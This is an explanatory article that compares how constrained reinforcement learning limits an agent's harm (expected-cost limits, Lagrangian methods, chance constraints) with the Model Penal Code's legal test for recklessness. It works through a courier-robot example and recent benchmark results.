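# Risk limits in constrained reinforcement learning compared with the legal test for recklessness

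## Background: how an agent's risk limit and the law's risk limit are stated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that the designer attaches to outcomes. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, which records harm, and a limit on that number. Researchers use it for tasks such as driving or controlling a robot, where the fastest way to do the job is often dangerous.

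Criminal law also limits dangerous conduct, but it states the limit in words. The most influential American wording comes from the Model Penal Code, under which a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Both this limit and the agent's permit some risks and forbid others.

### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto give the standard account in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook. At each time step, the agent observes the state, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then produces a reward and a new state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible new state, given the current state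 and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't also depend on anything earlier. If an earlier event still matters, the designer must include it in the state.

Take a courier robot that makes 100 deliveries a day and chooses one of three routes for each.

| Route | Reward per trip | Chance of an accident per trip | People injured in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath | 1 point | none | none |
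| Road | 2 points | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Bus lane | 2 points | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |

The actions are the three routes. The state consists of the number of deliveries left and the outcome of the last trip. A trip by road leads to "nobody hurt" with probability 999 in 1,000 and to "one person hurt" with probability 1 in 1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the chances stay the same all day, and the deliveries continue after an accident. A real courier's state would also include traffic, weather and many other conditions.

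A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It can be rigid (always take the road) or random (take the footpath nine times in ten and the road otherwise). A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, which for the courier means one day's deliveries. A single policy can produce many different trajectories, some with accidents and some without. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the probability of a trajectory as a product. With the reward terms left out, it reads:

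p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Here τ is the trajectory, s₀ the starting state, π(a|s) the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′|s, a) the probability that this action leads to state s′. Training changes only the π terms, so the courier can learn to use the road less but cannot make it safer. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of every possible day, and therefore of every possible amount of harm. This lets a designer define the risk of a policy and set a limit on it.

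In the basic version of the problem, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The courier earns 100 points for a day on the footpath and 200 for a day on the road or in the bus lane. An agent trained on this reward alone would never use the footpath, and it would have no reason to choose the road over the bus lane or vice versa, because injuries don't affect the reward.

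### Why harm gets a number of its own

The obvious fix is to subtract points for accidents. In Sutton and Barto's example, a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office earns one point per can and loses three whenever its battery runs flat and it has to be rescued. Three cans therefore offset one rescue, so if searching turns up enough cans, the best policy is to keep searching on a low battery and accept an occasional rescue. That does little harm in an office, but if the penalty were for injuries instead of rescues, the same reward function could make it best to accept occasional injuries in order to collect more cans.

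Sutton and Barto's approach rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. Constrained reinforcement learning sets that idea aside, at least for safety, and records harm as a cost, a number kept separate from reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives several reasons for this separation. One is that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point. Below a certain level of harm, further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer, whereas more reward is always better. Another is that prohibitions can be reused across tasks. A reward function for assembling widgets is of little use to a robot that assembles something else, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. Ray and colleagues offer this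 second reason as a conjecture, and their experiments do not test it.

Someone still has to decide what the cost measures. Ray and colleagues released their paper with Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks in which the cost is by default 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 at every other step. Under that scheme, a road accident that injures one person and a bus-lane crash that injures 50 would each have a cost of 1. Here the courier's cost is the number of people injured, so the accident has a cost of 1 and the crash a cost of 50, but the mathematics doesn't require that choice.

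Critics of the constrained approach argue that a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe agent just as a badly designed reward function can, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues accept that costs need specifying, but reply that the methods for learning reward functions from human data can learn cost functions too. That is true, though a learned cost function can also be wrong. If the courier startles cyclists into traffic and nobody records their injuries as costs, those injuries add nothing to the total cost, and no limit on that total will reduce them.

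### Constraints and penalties

A penalty is a deduction from reward. The designer sets the deduction per unit of harm, and the agent maximises what remains. A constraint is a limit that must hold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the constrained task as an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) with a separate constraint. The agent maximises expected reward over policies π, subject to f(π) ≤ 0. In most versions, f(π) is the policy's harm, measured in some agreed way, minus the permitted level. A policy that exceeds this level is ruled out, whatever its expected reward.

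OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement illustrates the difference between a fixed penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, it may be profitable to "drive recklessly", in the everyday sense of the word, and pay the fines. Under a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

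With a fixed fine, the designer learns the collision rate only after training. Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can check beforehand which fine will produce which level of safety, that too small a fine leaves the agent unsafe, and that too large a fine may stop it learning anything. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Getting within a percentage point of that target took seven full training runs with a fixed fine, whereas a constrained method can do it in one.

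Patience does not always solve the problem either, because sometimes no fine is right. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) has a small example with two states, left and right, and two scores. The agent should maximise score A while keeping the average of score B at zero or above. Moving from left to right adds 1 to A and takes 1 from B. Staying on the right adds 1 to both, and staying on the left adds nothing. Only the first step counts. Suppose the agent starts on the left three times in four:

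- If it always moves, B averages −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, which breaks the limit.
- If it never moves, B averages 0.25. The limit holds with room to spare, but A averages only 0.25.
- If it moves one time in three, B averages −0.25 + 0.25 = 0 and A averages 0.5, the best result within the limit.

If the two scores are merged into one reward, A + λB, with a fixed weight λ, then moving is worth 1 − λ and staying on the left is worth 0. When λ is below 1 the agent should always move, and when λ is above 1 it should never move. At exactly 1 every policy ties, including those that break the limit, so no value of λ singles out moving one time in three. Zahavy and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, reach the general result that constrained problems belong to a wider class that a single fixed reward function cannot capture. Outside reinforcement learning, Ramirez and colleagues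 give an example where the right answer is not even among the tied ones. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some level. As the penalty coefficient passes 1, the penalised solution jumps from one end of the range to the other. At exactly 1 the two ends tie, but the constrained solution lies between them, so no coefficient reaches it.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that fixed penalties weaken accountability, which matters more for a comparison with law. Outsiders can check whether a stated level is met and argue about the level itself, and anyone who relaxes it does so openly. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues think penalties may suit soft preferences better, and they warn that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data.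 Still, a constraint looks more like a legal rule than a penalty does, because it sorts conduct into what is allowed and what is not.

### The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and legal scholars, adopted the Model Penal Code in 1962. The Code is a template for legislatures and has no legal force itself. The foreword to the Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) lists 34 states that enacted new criminal codes between 1962 and 1983, and all drew on the model, some far more than others. According to the Institute's web page on the Code, courts still cite it, and the parts recently re-examined concern sentencing and sexual assault. A model jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts repeats the central phrase of the Code's recklessness wording for the offence of recklessly creating a risk of widespread injury, which includes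 serious injury to five or more people.

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* ranks four states of mind in which a person can commit an offence. Someone acts purposely when causing the result is their conscious object, and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain. Recklessness comes next, then negligence. If the law that creates an offence does not mention a state of mind, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

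Under § 2.02(2)(c), a person acts recklessly towards an element of an offence, such as an injury, when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the element exists or will follow from what he does. Given "the nature and purpose of the actor's conduct" and what he knew about the circumstances, disregarding the risk must involve "a gross deviation from the standard of conduct" of a law-abiding person in his situation.

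The definition has four parts: awareness of the risk, substantiality, unjustifiability, and gross deviation from law-abiding conduct. The definition of negligence also includes a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation, but there the person only *should* have been aware of the risk. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, accordingly treats awareness as a subjective test of what the accused actually knew, and the acceptability of the risk as an objective one. The Code's text contains no numerical threshold. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, on a provision modelled on the Code's, says that precision about the relevant risks is impossible and that a proper purpose can excuse even a substantial one.

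The courier robot cannot itself be reckless in this sense, though the people who train it and send it out can. The Code's "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations, and as Ashton notes, an algorithm has no legal personality and so cannot commit a crime. Comparing the two limits therefore means comparing what someone would have to measure, know or weigh to apply each to the same robot on the same three routes.

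Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of risk. Wachi and colleagues count seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. Accidents in the bus lane are ten times rarer than on the road but injure fifty times as many people, so whether a limit counts against the courier using the road or the bus lane depends on what it measures. A court would also consider what the operator knew and what the deliveries were for, so the question is which parts of the legal definition a formal limit captures and which it leaves out.

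## Limits on the expected amount of harm

The most widely used formal limit caps the average amount of harm. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with a cost at each step and a limit d on the expected total cost. The agent's problem is then to

maximise E[R] over policies π, subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward of a trajectory and C is its total cost. E is the expected value, the average over every trajectory the policy might produce, weighted by probability. Wachi and colleagues, like most of the field, take their definition of the problem from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Many versions discount later rewards and costs, so that they count for less than early ones, but the courier's day is short enough that discounting is unnecessary. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also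 lets a designer set several limits, one for each kind of harm.

Suppose the courier's operator sets d at 0.01 injuries a day, or an average of one every 100 days. A road trip causes an expected 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 injuries, and a bus-lane trip causes an expected 1/10,000 × 50 = 0.005. The limit therefore allows 10 road trips or 2 bus-lane trips a day, and the courier must take the footpath for the rest.

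| Day's deliveries | Expected injuries | Reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by road, 90 by footpath | 0.01 | 110 | yes |
| 2 by bus lane, 98 by footpath | 0.01 | 102 | yes |
| 100 by road | 0.1 | 200 | no |
| 100 by bus lane | 0.5 | 200 | no |

Each bus-lane trip uses up five times as much of the limit as a road trip, because only the product of probability and severity matters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring one person counts the same as a 1 in 50,000 chance of injuring 50.

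### Occupancy measures and linear programs

For the courier, the best policy is easy to find by hand. In larger problems it helps to stop thinking about policies and count visits instead. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a. Once the designer has these counts, the expected totals are simple sums:

- expected reward = Σ μ(s, a) × r(s, a)
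- expected cost = Σ μ(s, a) × c(s, a)

The counts can't be arbitrary, because the agent has to arrive in a state before it can act there. For every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + Σₛ,ₐ p(s′|s, a) × μ(s, a)

The left side is the expected number of visits to s′. The right side is the chance of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals from elsewhere. If the designer knows the transition probabilities p, the counts are the only unknowns, and no two of them are multiplied together. The task is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The same task is not linear when written in terms of the policy, because the probability of a trajectory contains a product of many policy terms.

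The courier's program can omit the state because the chances are the same all day. Let f, r and b be the expected numbers of trips by footpath, road and bus lane. The program is to maximise f + 2r + 2b, where f + r + b = 100, 0.001r + 0.005b ≤ 0.01 and no count is negative. Replacing a footpath trip with either of the others gains one point, but the road adds only a fifth as much expected harm as the bus lane, so the answer is r = 10, f = 90 and b = 0. The designer turns the counts back into a policy by dividing each action's count in a state by the total for that state, which here means taking the road on one trip in ten.

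Ten road trips at fixed times of day would give the same counts, so the linear program does not distinguish between the two policies. With a limit of 0.0105, the best count is 10.5 road trips, and the courier has to choose at random at least once to achieve it. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) notes another standard property of CMDPs, which is that some optimal policy depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. A courier who injures someone in the morning can therefore follow an optimal policy without changing the afternoon's driving.

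### The Lagrangian method

A linear program needs one unknown for every pair of state and action, which is hopeless for a robot that sees through a camera, and it needs transition probabilities that the designer rarely has. Most methods instead learn from trial runs and turn the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the number of reward points charged per unit of cost, or, in a phrase from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "a learned price of constraint violation". Training goes as follows:

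1. Choose a starting value for λ, often zero.
2. Replace the reward at each step with reward minus λ times cost, and improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost.
4. If the estimate is above d, raise λ. If it is below d, lower λ, though never below zero. The size of the change is proportional to the gap.
5. Go back to step 2.

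*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) explains why this can work. If rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare, then at the right multiplier λ, the highest value of E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) equals the highest expected reward available within the limit. Mathematicians call this a zero duality gap. The result assumes that the policy can take any form. When a neural network represents the policy, Paternain and colleagues show that a gap can open but shrinks in proportion to the network's approximation error.

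The courier's multiplier should be 1,000 points per injury. At that rate a road trip is worth 2 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 point, the same as a footpath trip, and a bus-lane trip is worth −3. A day spent entirely on the road scores 200 − 1,000 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 110, as do a day on the footpath and the correct mixture. The multiplier therefore gives the right score but does not identify the right policy, which no fixed weight could do in Szepesvári's two-state example either.

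Suppose that during training λ is 950, the agent finds the best policy for each multiplier, and step 4 changes λ by 10,000 times the gap. At 950 the courier takes the road all day. Its expected cost is 0.1, which is 0.09 too high, so λ rises to 1,850. The courier then stays on the footpath, and λ falls by 100 a round for nine rounds until it returns to 950 and the cycle repeats. Over the ten rounds the courier averages 10 road trips, 0.01 expected injuries and 110 points a day, which matches the linear program's answer. But a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets either the policy from the first round, whose expected cost is ten times the limit, or the policy from the other nine, which takes no risk.

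Real training changes the policy gradually, so the swings are usually gentler, but they are still a well-known problem. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) suggest two causes in *SGPC*. One is the mechanism just described. The other is that the agent learns its estimates of future reward mostly from unsafe or borderline behaviour, so they may be unreliable once it behaves safely.

Several remedies change how the multiplier is adjusted. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed using a PID controller, a type also used in thermostats and cruise control. The basic rule reacts to the accumulated excess over the limit, while the PID version also reacts to the current excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats both earlier rules as special cases.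 In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the exact best multiplier is as high as possible if the policy is over the limit and zero if it is under. Their smoother rule met the average-cost limit in all six settings they tested.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, was an influential early attempt to keep a neural-network policy within its limit throughout training, rather than only at the end. At each update, it searches only the policies close to the current one (the trust region). Among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If every nearby policy is over the limit, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. CPO does not use a multiplier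 that drifts from round to round.

Suppose the courier takes the road on 8 percent of trips and the trust region allows a change of 3 percentage points. Maximizing reward alone would raise that share to 11 percent. The expected cost would then be 0.011, which is over the limit, so CPO stops at 10 percent and stays there.

The theory behind CPO bounds how far an update can overshoot the limit, but the practical algorithm relies on approximations and on estimates of harm from a sample of runs. At 10 road trips a day, 1,000 simulated days would contain about 10 accidents, give or take 3, so the estimate could easily be off by a third. In the 2025 MIT doctoral thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Feng attributes many violations in CMDP methods to such errors combined with updates that maximize reward. These updates take the policy right up to the limit, where small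 errors are most likely to cause a violation. Feng's algorithm becomes more cautious when a violation looks likely, and it had up to 99 percent fewer violations than the strongest existing methods at comparable task performance.

In Ray and colleagues' 2019 experiments, simple Lagrangian methods matched or beat more complex methods, including CPO. Later researchers kept CPO's idea of small, constrained updates but simplified the calculation, and CPO is now mainly a point of reference.

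### How well current methods meet the limit

The standard test is Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons, push objects or circle an area while avoiding hazards. Its velocity tasks penalise moving too fast. Researchers usually set the limit at an average cost of 25 per run.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) compared eight methods on 16 navigation tasks, training each five times and testing every trained agent on 1,000 runs. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the multiplier with the popular learning algorithm PPO, kept its average cost within the limit of 25 on 9 of the 16. On its hardest task, which involves a car robot and buttons, the average cost was 52.7, more than twice the limit, and the robot achieved almost nothing. A Lagrangian version of another algorithm, SAC,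 met the limit on 5 tasks. Adding the PID controller to steady the multiplier raised that to only 6, and the results varied so much between training runs that the difference means little.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires's own method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), met the limit on all 16 tasks, with average costs between 5.0 and 17.2, and earned more reward than any of the other methods. UCP is also a Lagrangian method, but it penalises only the part of each run's cost that exceeds the limit, so its target is stricter than the benchmark's. Some of its advantage comes from better estimates of future reward and cost. To separate the effect of these estimates from that of the stricter target, they gave the same improvements to a plain Lagrangian agent with a limit on average cost. That agent earned much more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on most tasks, but its average cost was within the limit of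 25 on only 5 of the 16.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on which agents train up to 200 times faster than on comparable older ones, which makes repeated experiments practical. They ran seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. No method was best in every case, and learning to act safely from camera images rather than a list of sensor readings remained largely unsolved.

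An agent can meet the limit and still cause harm that it could have avoided without losing reward. UCP lets the designer choose the limit after training. In the velocity tasks, when Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave the four-legged "Ant" robot a limit of 0, it averaged a cost of 0.9 and a reward of about 3,290. With a limit of 25, it averaged a cost of 24.8 and a reward of about 3,089, so it used nearly the whole allowance without earning more reward. Agents in these tasks tended to move at unsafe speeds early in a run and slow down once they had used up the allowance.

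The definition of a CMDP permits this. Cost below the limit has no effect on the agent's score, so two policies that earn the same reward within the limit are equally good. If the courier's operator raised the limit to 0.5 injuries a day, the agent could make all 100 trips by road or all 100 by bus lane. Either choice would earn 200 points, and the CMDP would not favour the road, even though it causes a fifth as many injuries as the bus lane.

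### What an average does not control

A limit on average harm also does not determine how that harm is spread across runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-action problem. Going left earns one point, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was. Going right ends the run. The agent should earn as much as possible while keeping expected damage at or below c.

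Consider policies that look only at the current state. Since the state never changes before the run ends, such a policy amounts to a fixed probability q of going left. The expected number of left moves is q/(1 − q), and setting this equal to c gives q = c/(1 + c). With c = 5, the agent goes left five times in six. Its average damage is exactly 5, as the limit requires, but the damage in a single run can be almost anything:

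- In 17 percent of runs it does no damage at all.
- In 33 percent it does more than 5 units.
- In 2.6 percent it does 20 units or more.

An agent that goes left exactly five times and then right has the same average damage and reward, but neither varies between runs. This policy also satisfies the CMDP's constraint, and the two policies are equally good by its objective. However, the agent must remember how much damage it has done to follow this policy, and the usual argument for CMDPs is that such memory is unnecessary. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining damage allowance to the state and require every run to stay within the allowance.

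The same thing happens in larger tasks. In one of the navigation tasks, where a car robot drives to a series of goals, Moghimi and Ávila Pires recorded how often each agent went over 25 in a single run:

| Agent | Average reward | Average cost | Runs above 25 | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the average | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| UCP (penalty on the excess only) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
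| UCP trained for this one limit | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The first agent passes the benchmark comfortably, but nearly three in ten of its runs go over the limit, typically by a wide margin. In a more extreme case, from one of the circling tasks, an agent with a limit on the average had an average cost of only 4.5 and went over 25 in about one run in 500, but those few runs averaged 300.

Gan and Mandal raise a related objection about timing. A CMDP measures expected cost from the start of the run, so a policy can be within its limit at the start and far outside it later. Suppose the courier draws lots each morning, with a one-in-ten chance of making every delivery by road that day, and otherwise keeps to the footpath. Before the draw, the expected number of injuries is 0.01. After an unlucky draw it is 0.1, ten times the limit, but the policy still satisfies the constraint. The Model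 Penal Code assesses a risk in light of the circumstances known to the actor, and an operator who has seen the unlucky draw knows that the expected number of injuries that day is 0.1.

Gan and Mandal instead require the expected cost of the rest of the run to stay within a limit after every possible history. Under this rule, an agent can sometimes earn more by remembering what has happened. In their example, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state, where the agent can earn one point at a cost of one. The limit allows that cost after only one of the starting states. An agent that sees only the third state must therefore always refuse the point, while one that remembers where it started can take it half the time. They also prove that finding even an approximately best policy without memory is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does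 it efficiently in every case. For policies with memory, they give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as the designer likes to earning the best reward and meeting the limits.

### Markov's inequality

A limit on the average does say something about probability. If cost can't be negative, Markov's inequality holds for any positive number k:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k

Runs that cause at least k units of harm contribute at least k times their probability to the average harm. Harm is never negative, so other runs can't offset this contribution. The probability of such runs is therefore at most the average harm divided by k.

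The courier's limit of 0.01 keeps the chance that anyone is injured on a given day to at most 1 percent, and the chance that 50 or more people are injured to at most 1 in 5,000. Permitted policies can nearly reach each bound. Ten road trips carry a 0.996 percent chance of at least one injury, and two bus-lane trips carry almost exactly a 1 in 5,000 chance of injuring 50 people.

The bound is much weaker when harm is common. An average limit of 25 guarantees nothing about the chance that a run reaches 25 or more, because the inequality caps that chance at 100 percent. For the agent whose measured average was 19.2, the inequality allows up to 77 percent of runs to reach 25, while the actual figure was about 29 percent. To guarantee a chance of 1 percent or less with this inequality, the designer would have to lower the average limit to 0.25. The most cautious agent in the table achieved 0.7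 percent with an average more than ten times that limit.

Designers sometimes limit the expected number of unsafe steps in order to limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, an approach Wachi and colleagues describe. If the expected number is at most δ, the probability is at most δ too, and the designer can use any CMDP method. This limit is stricter than necessary because it also counts unsafe steps after the first, so it can rule out policies whose probability of harm is acceptable.

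## Limits on the probability of harm

A designer can also limit the probability of harm directly, instead of lowering the average until the probability is small enough. A chance constraint requires the probability of some bad event to be at most δ, the risk allowance:

maximise E[R] over policies π, subject to P(bad event) ≤ δ

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper set out the idea in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, a 1959 paper on planning when some of the quantities are random. Control engineers took it up for systems that run over time and face random disturbances. They can guarantee that such a system stays safe only up to some probability, as Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023). Reinforcement learning researchers came to the subject late. In 2015, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues wrote in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement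 Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that constrained versions of risk-sensitive learning had "largely gone unaddressed".

### Three events a designer can limit

The bad event can be any of the following, where U is the set of unsafe states:

- **Harm at one step.** P(sₜ is in U) ≤ δ, for each step t separately. This is an individual chance constraint.
- **Harm at any time.** P(sₜ is in U for at least one t) ≤ δ. This is a joint chance constraint, and it covers the whole trajectory.
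- **Total cost above a budget.** P(C > d) ≤ δ, where C is the trajectory's total cost and d is the budget.

For the courier, a state is unsafe if the last trip hurt someone. The table gives the most trips each limit allows on one route if the courier takes the footpath for the rest of the day.

| Event | Risk allowance | Trips by road | Trips by bus lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident on a given trip | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
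| Accident at any time in the day | 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 |
| More than 10 people injured in the day | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

Under the per-trip limit, every road trip is just within the allowance, so the courier can take the road all day. The chance of at least one accident that day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. Engineers still use per-step limits for systems that run indefinitely. Under mild assumptions, the probability of never having an accident falls to zero over an endless run, so no policy could meet a joint limit. For tasks that end, Schmid and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the whole trajectory is usually more meaningful. A similar choice arises in law about which unit of conduct to assess.

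The joint limit of 1 percent a day allows 10 road trips, which carry a risk of 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996. An eleventh would raise it to 0.0109. The limit also allows 100 bus-lane trips, which carry a risk of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ = 0.00995. These earn 200 points against 110, so the bus lane is the best policy. It causes an expected 0.5 injuries a day, 50 times as many as the ten road trips. The limit of 0.01 on expected injuries allowed only two bus-lane trips.

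A budget takes severity into account, but only in whether the total harm exceeds the budget. More than ten separate road accidents in a day are practically impossible, so the limit in the last row does not restrict use of the road, although 100 road trips cause an expected 0.1 injuries. A single bus-lane crash exceeds the budget, and would do so whether it injured 11 people or 500.

### Why the joint form is hard

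Designers usually compute the best policy by dynamic programming. They start at the last step, find the best action in each state, and use the resulting values to find the best action one step earlier. This works when the current state contains everything that matters for the rest of the run, which it doesn't under a joint constraint. An accident on the last trip uses up risk allowance if the day has been safe so far, but makes no difference to the constraint if someone has already been hurt. The best action at a given street corner and hour can therefore depend on whether anyone was hurt earlier that day.

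The set of permitted policies also may not be convex, meaning that averaging the action probabilities of two permitted policies can produce one that is not permitted. Suppose the courier has two trips left and one unit of damage left in its budget, and a shortcut always does one unit of damage. Taking the shortcut only on the first trip stays within budget, and so does taking it only on the second. The average of these two policies takes the shortcut with probability one half on each trip, so a quarter of the time it takes the shortcut twice and goes over budget. All three policies cause one unit of damage on average, so a limit on average damage would permit either all three or none. When the set is not convex, a method that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck at one permitted policy because the policies between it and a better one are not permitted.

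If a single coin toss before the first trip decides which of the two original policies the agent follows throughout, the agent never breaks the budget. Schmid and colleagues therefore let the designer choose at random between complete policies. The achievable combinations of performance and safety then form a convex set, and the multiplier method from the previous section finds the best of them without a duality gap.

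### Adding memory to the state

To restore dynamic programming, Schmid and colleagues add one bit of memory to the state. Their method goes as follows:

1. Start with a flag set to 1. The first time the system enters an unsafe state, set the flag to 0 and leave it there.
2. The probability of a safe run now equals the expected value of the flag at the end, so the designer can treat safety like any other reward.
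3. Pay the agent λ points for finishing with the flag at 1, and find the best policy for that λ by dynamic programming.
4. Adjust λ as in the Lagrangian method, but so that each round halves the range in which the right value can lie.
5. Choose by lot between the two policies on either side of the right value, with odds that make the overall safety exactly what the limit requires.

For a limit on total cost, the agent needs to remember how much of the budget is left, so the designer adds the remaining budget to the state. It starts at d and falls by the amount of each cost as it occurs, like the damage allowance used by Castellano and colleagues. Wachi and colleagues prove that the total stays within budget exactly when every cost is within the budget remaining at that step. If later costs count for less, the remaining budget has to grow by a matching factor at each step. Tracking the budget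 also increases the number of states. A courier with a budget of ten injuries needs 12 versions of every state, one for each remaining budget from 0 to 10 and one for "overspent".

Under a joint limit, an agent that remembers a violation can also earn more by taking more risk afterwards. Suppose the bus lane is closed and the joint limit is 1 percent a day. The courier makes its first ten trips by road, then takes the footpath for the other 90 if nobody has been hurt and the road if someone has. The chance of at least one accident is still 0.996 percent, so the policy is within the limit. Compared with taking the footpath for the last 90 trips whatever happens, average reward rises from 110 to 110.9 and expected injuries rise from 0.01 to 0.0109. The legal test still applies after an injury, so a driver who injures someone in the morning can be found reckless for how they drive that afternoon.

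Schmid and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a simulated vehicle that random disturbances push off course. Under the optimal policy, a vehicle that has entered the forbidden area keeps driving through it whenever that improves the objective. They call such policies potentially "controversial", partly because the best policy may even involve planned failure on some runs. They say the formulation suits tasks in which a constraint no longer matters after the first violation.

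### Boole's inequality and risk allocation

The other way to recover a simpler problem is to replace the joint probability with something larger that adds up step by step. Boole's inequality says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(unsafe at some step) ≤ P(unsafe at step 1) + P(unsafe at step 2) + …

Capping the sum at δ is equivalent to limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, as described at the end of the previous section, and any CMDP method can handle that limit. Wachi and colleagues note that Ono, Pavone, Kuwata and Balaram used this inequality in 2015 to plan robotic space exploration.

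A designer can also divide δ among the steps and enforce each share separately. Control engineers call the set of shares a risk allocation, as in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026). The division affects which routes the courier can take. Splitting its 1 percent equally gives each of the 100 trips an allowance of 1 in 10,000. A courier that fixes its route for each trip in advance could then take the bus lane every time but never the road, whose risk is 1 in 1,000. Giving ten trips 1 in 1,000 each, and the others nothing, allows ten road trips. The baseline method in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) therefore treats the shares as unknowns and optimises them together with the controls.

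For the courier, the inequality is nearly exact because accidents on different trips are independent. Ten road trips have a sum of 0.01 and a true risk of 0.00996, and the difference comes from days with two or more accidents. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* identifies neglected correlations as the reason the method is overcautious. Suppose the road is safe on 999 days in 1,000, and on the remaining day a brake fault makes every road trip injure someone. Each trip still has a risk of 1 in 1,000, but so does the whole day, however many road trips the courier makes. A joint limit of 1 percent would allow all 100, while Boole's inequality would still allow only 10. Some of that caution is justified, because the 100-trip policy would injure 100 people on the bad day, and the joint probability counts that day once while the sum counts every injury.

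Counting unsafe steps separately can also rank policies wrongly. In an example from Schmid and colleagues, one policy has a 10 percent chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps and staying unsafe. Another has a 20 percent chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. The summed probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, so a planner that uses Boole's inequality picks the second policy, although it is twice as likely to fail. Raising the multiplier widens the gap between the two policies' penalties, so it doesn't correct the ranking.

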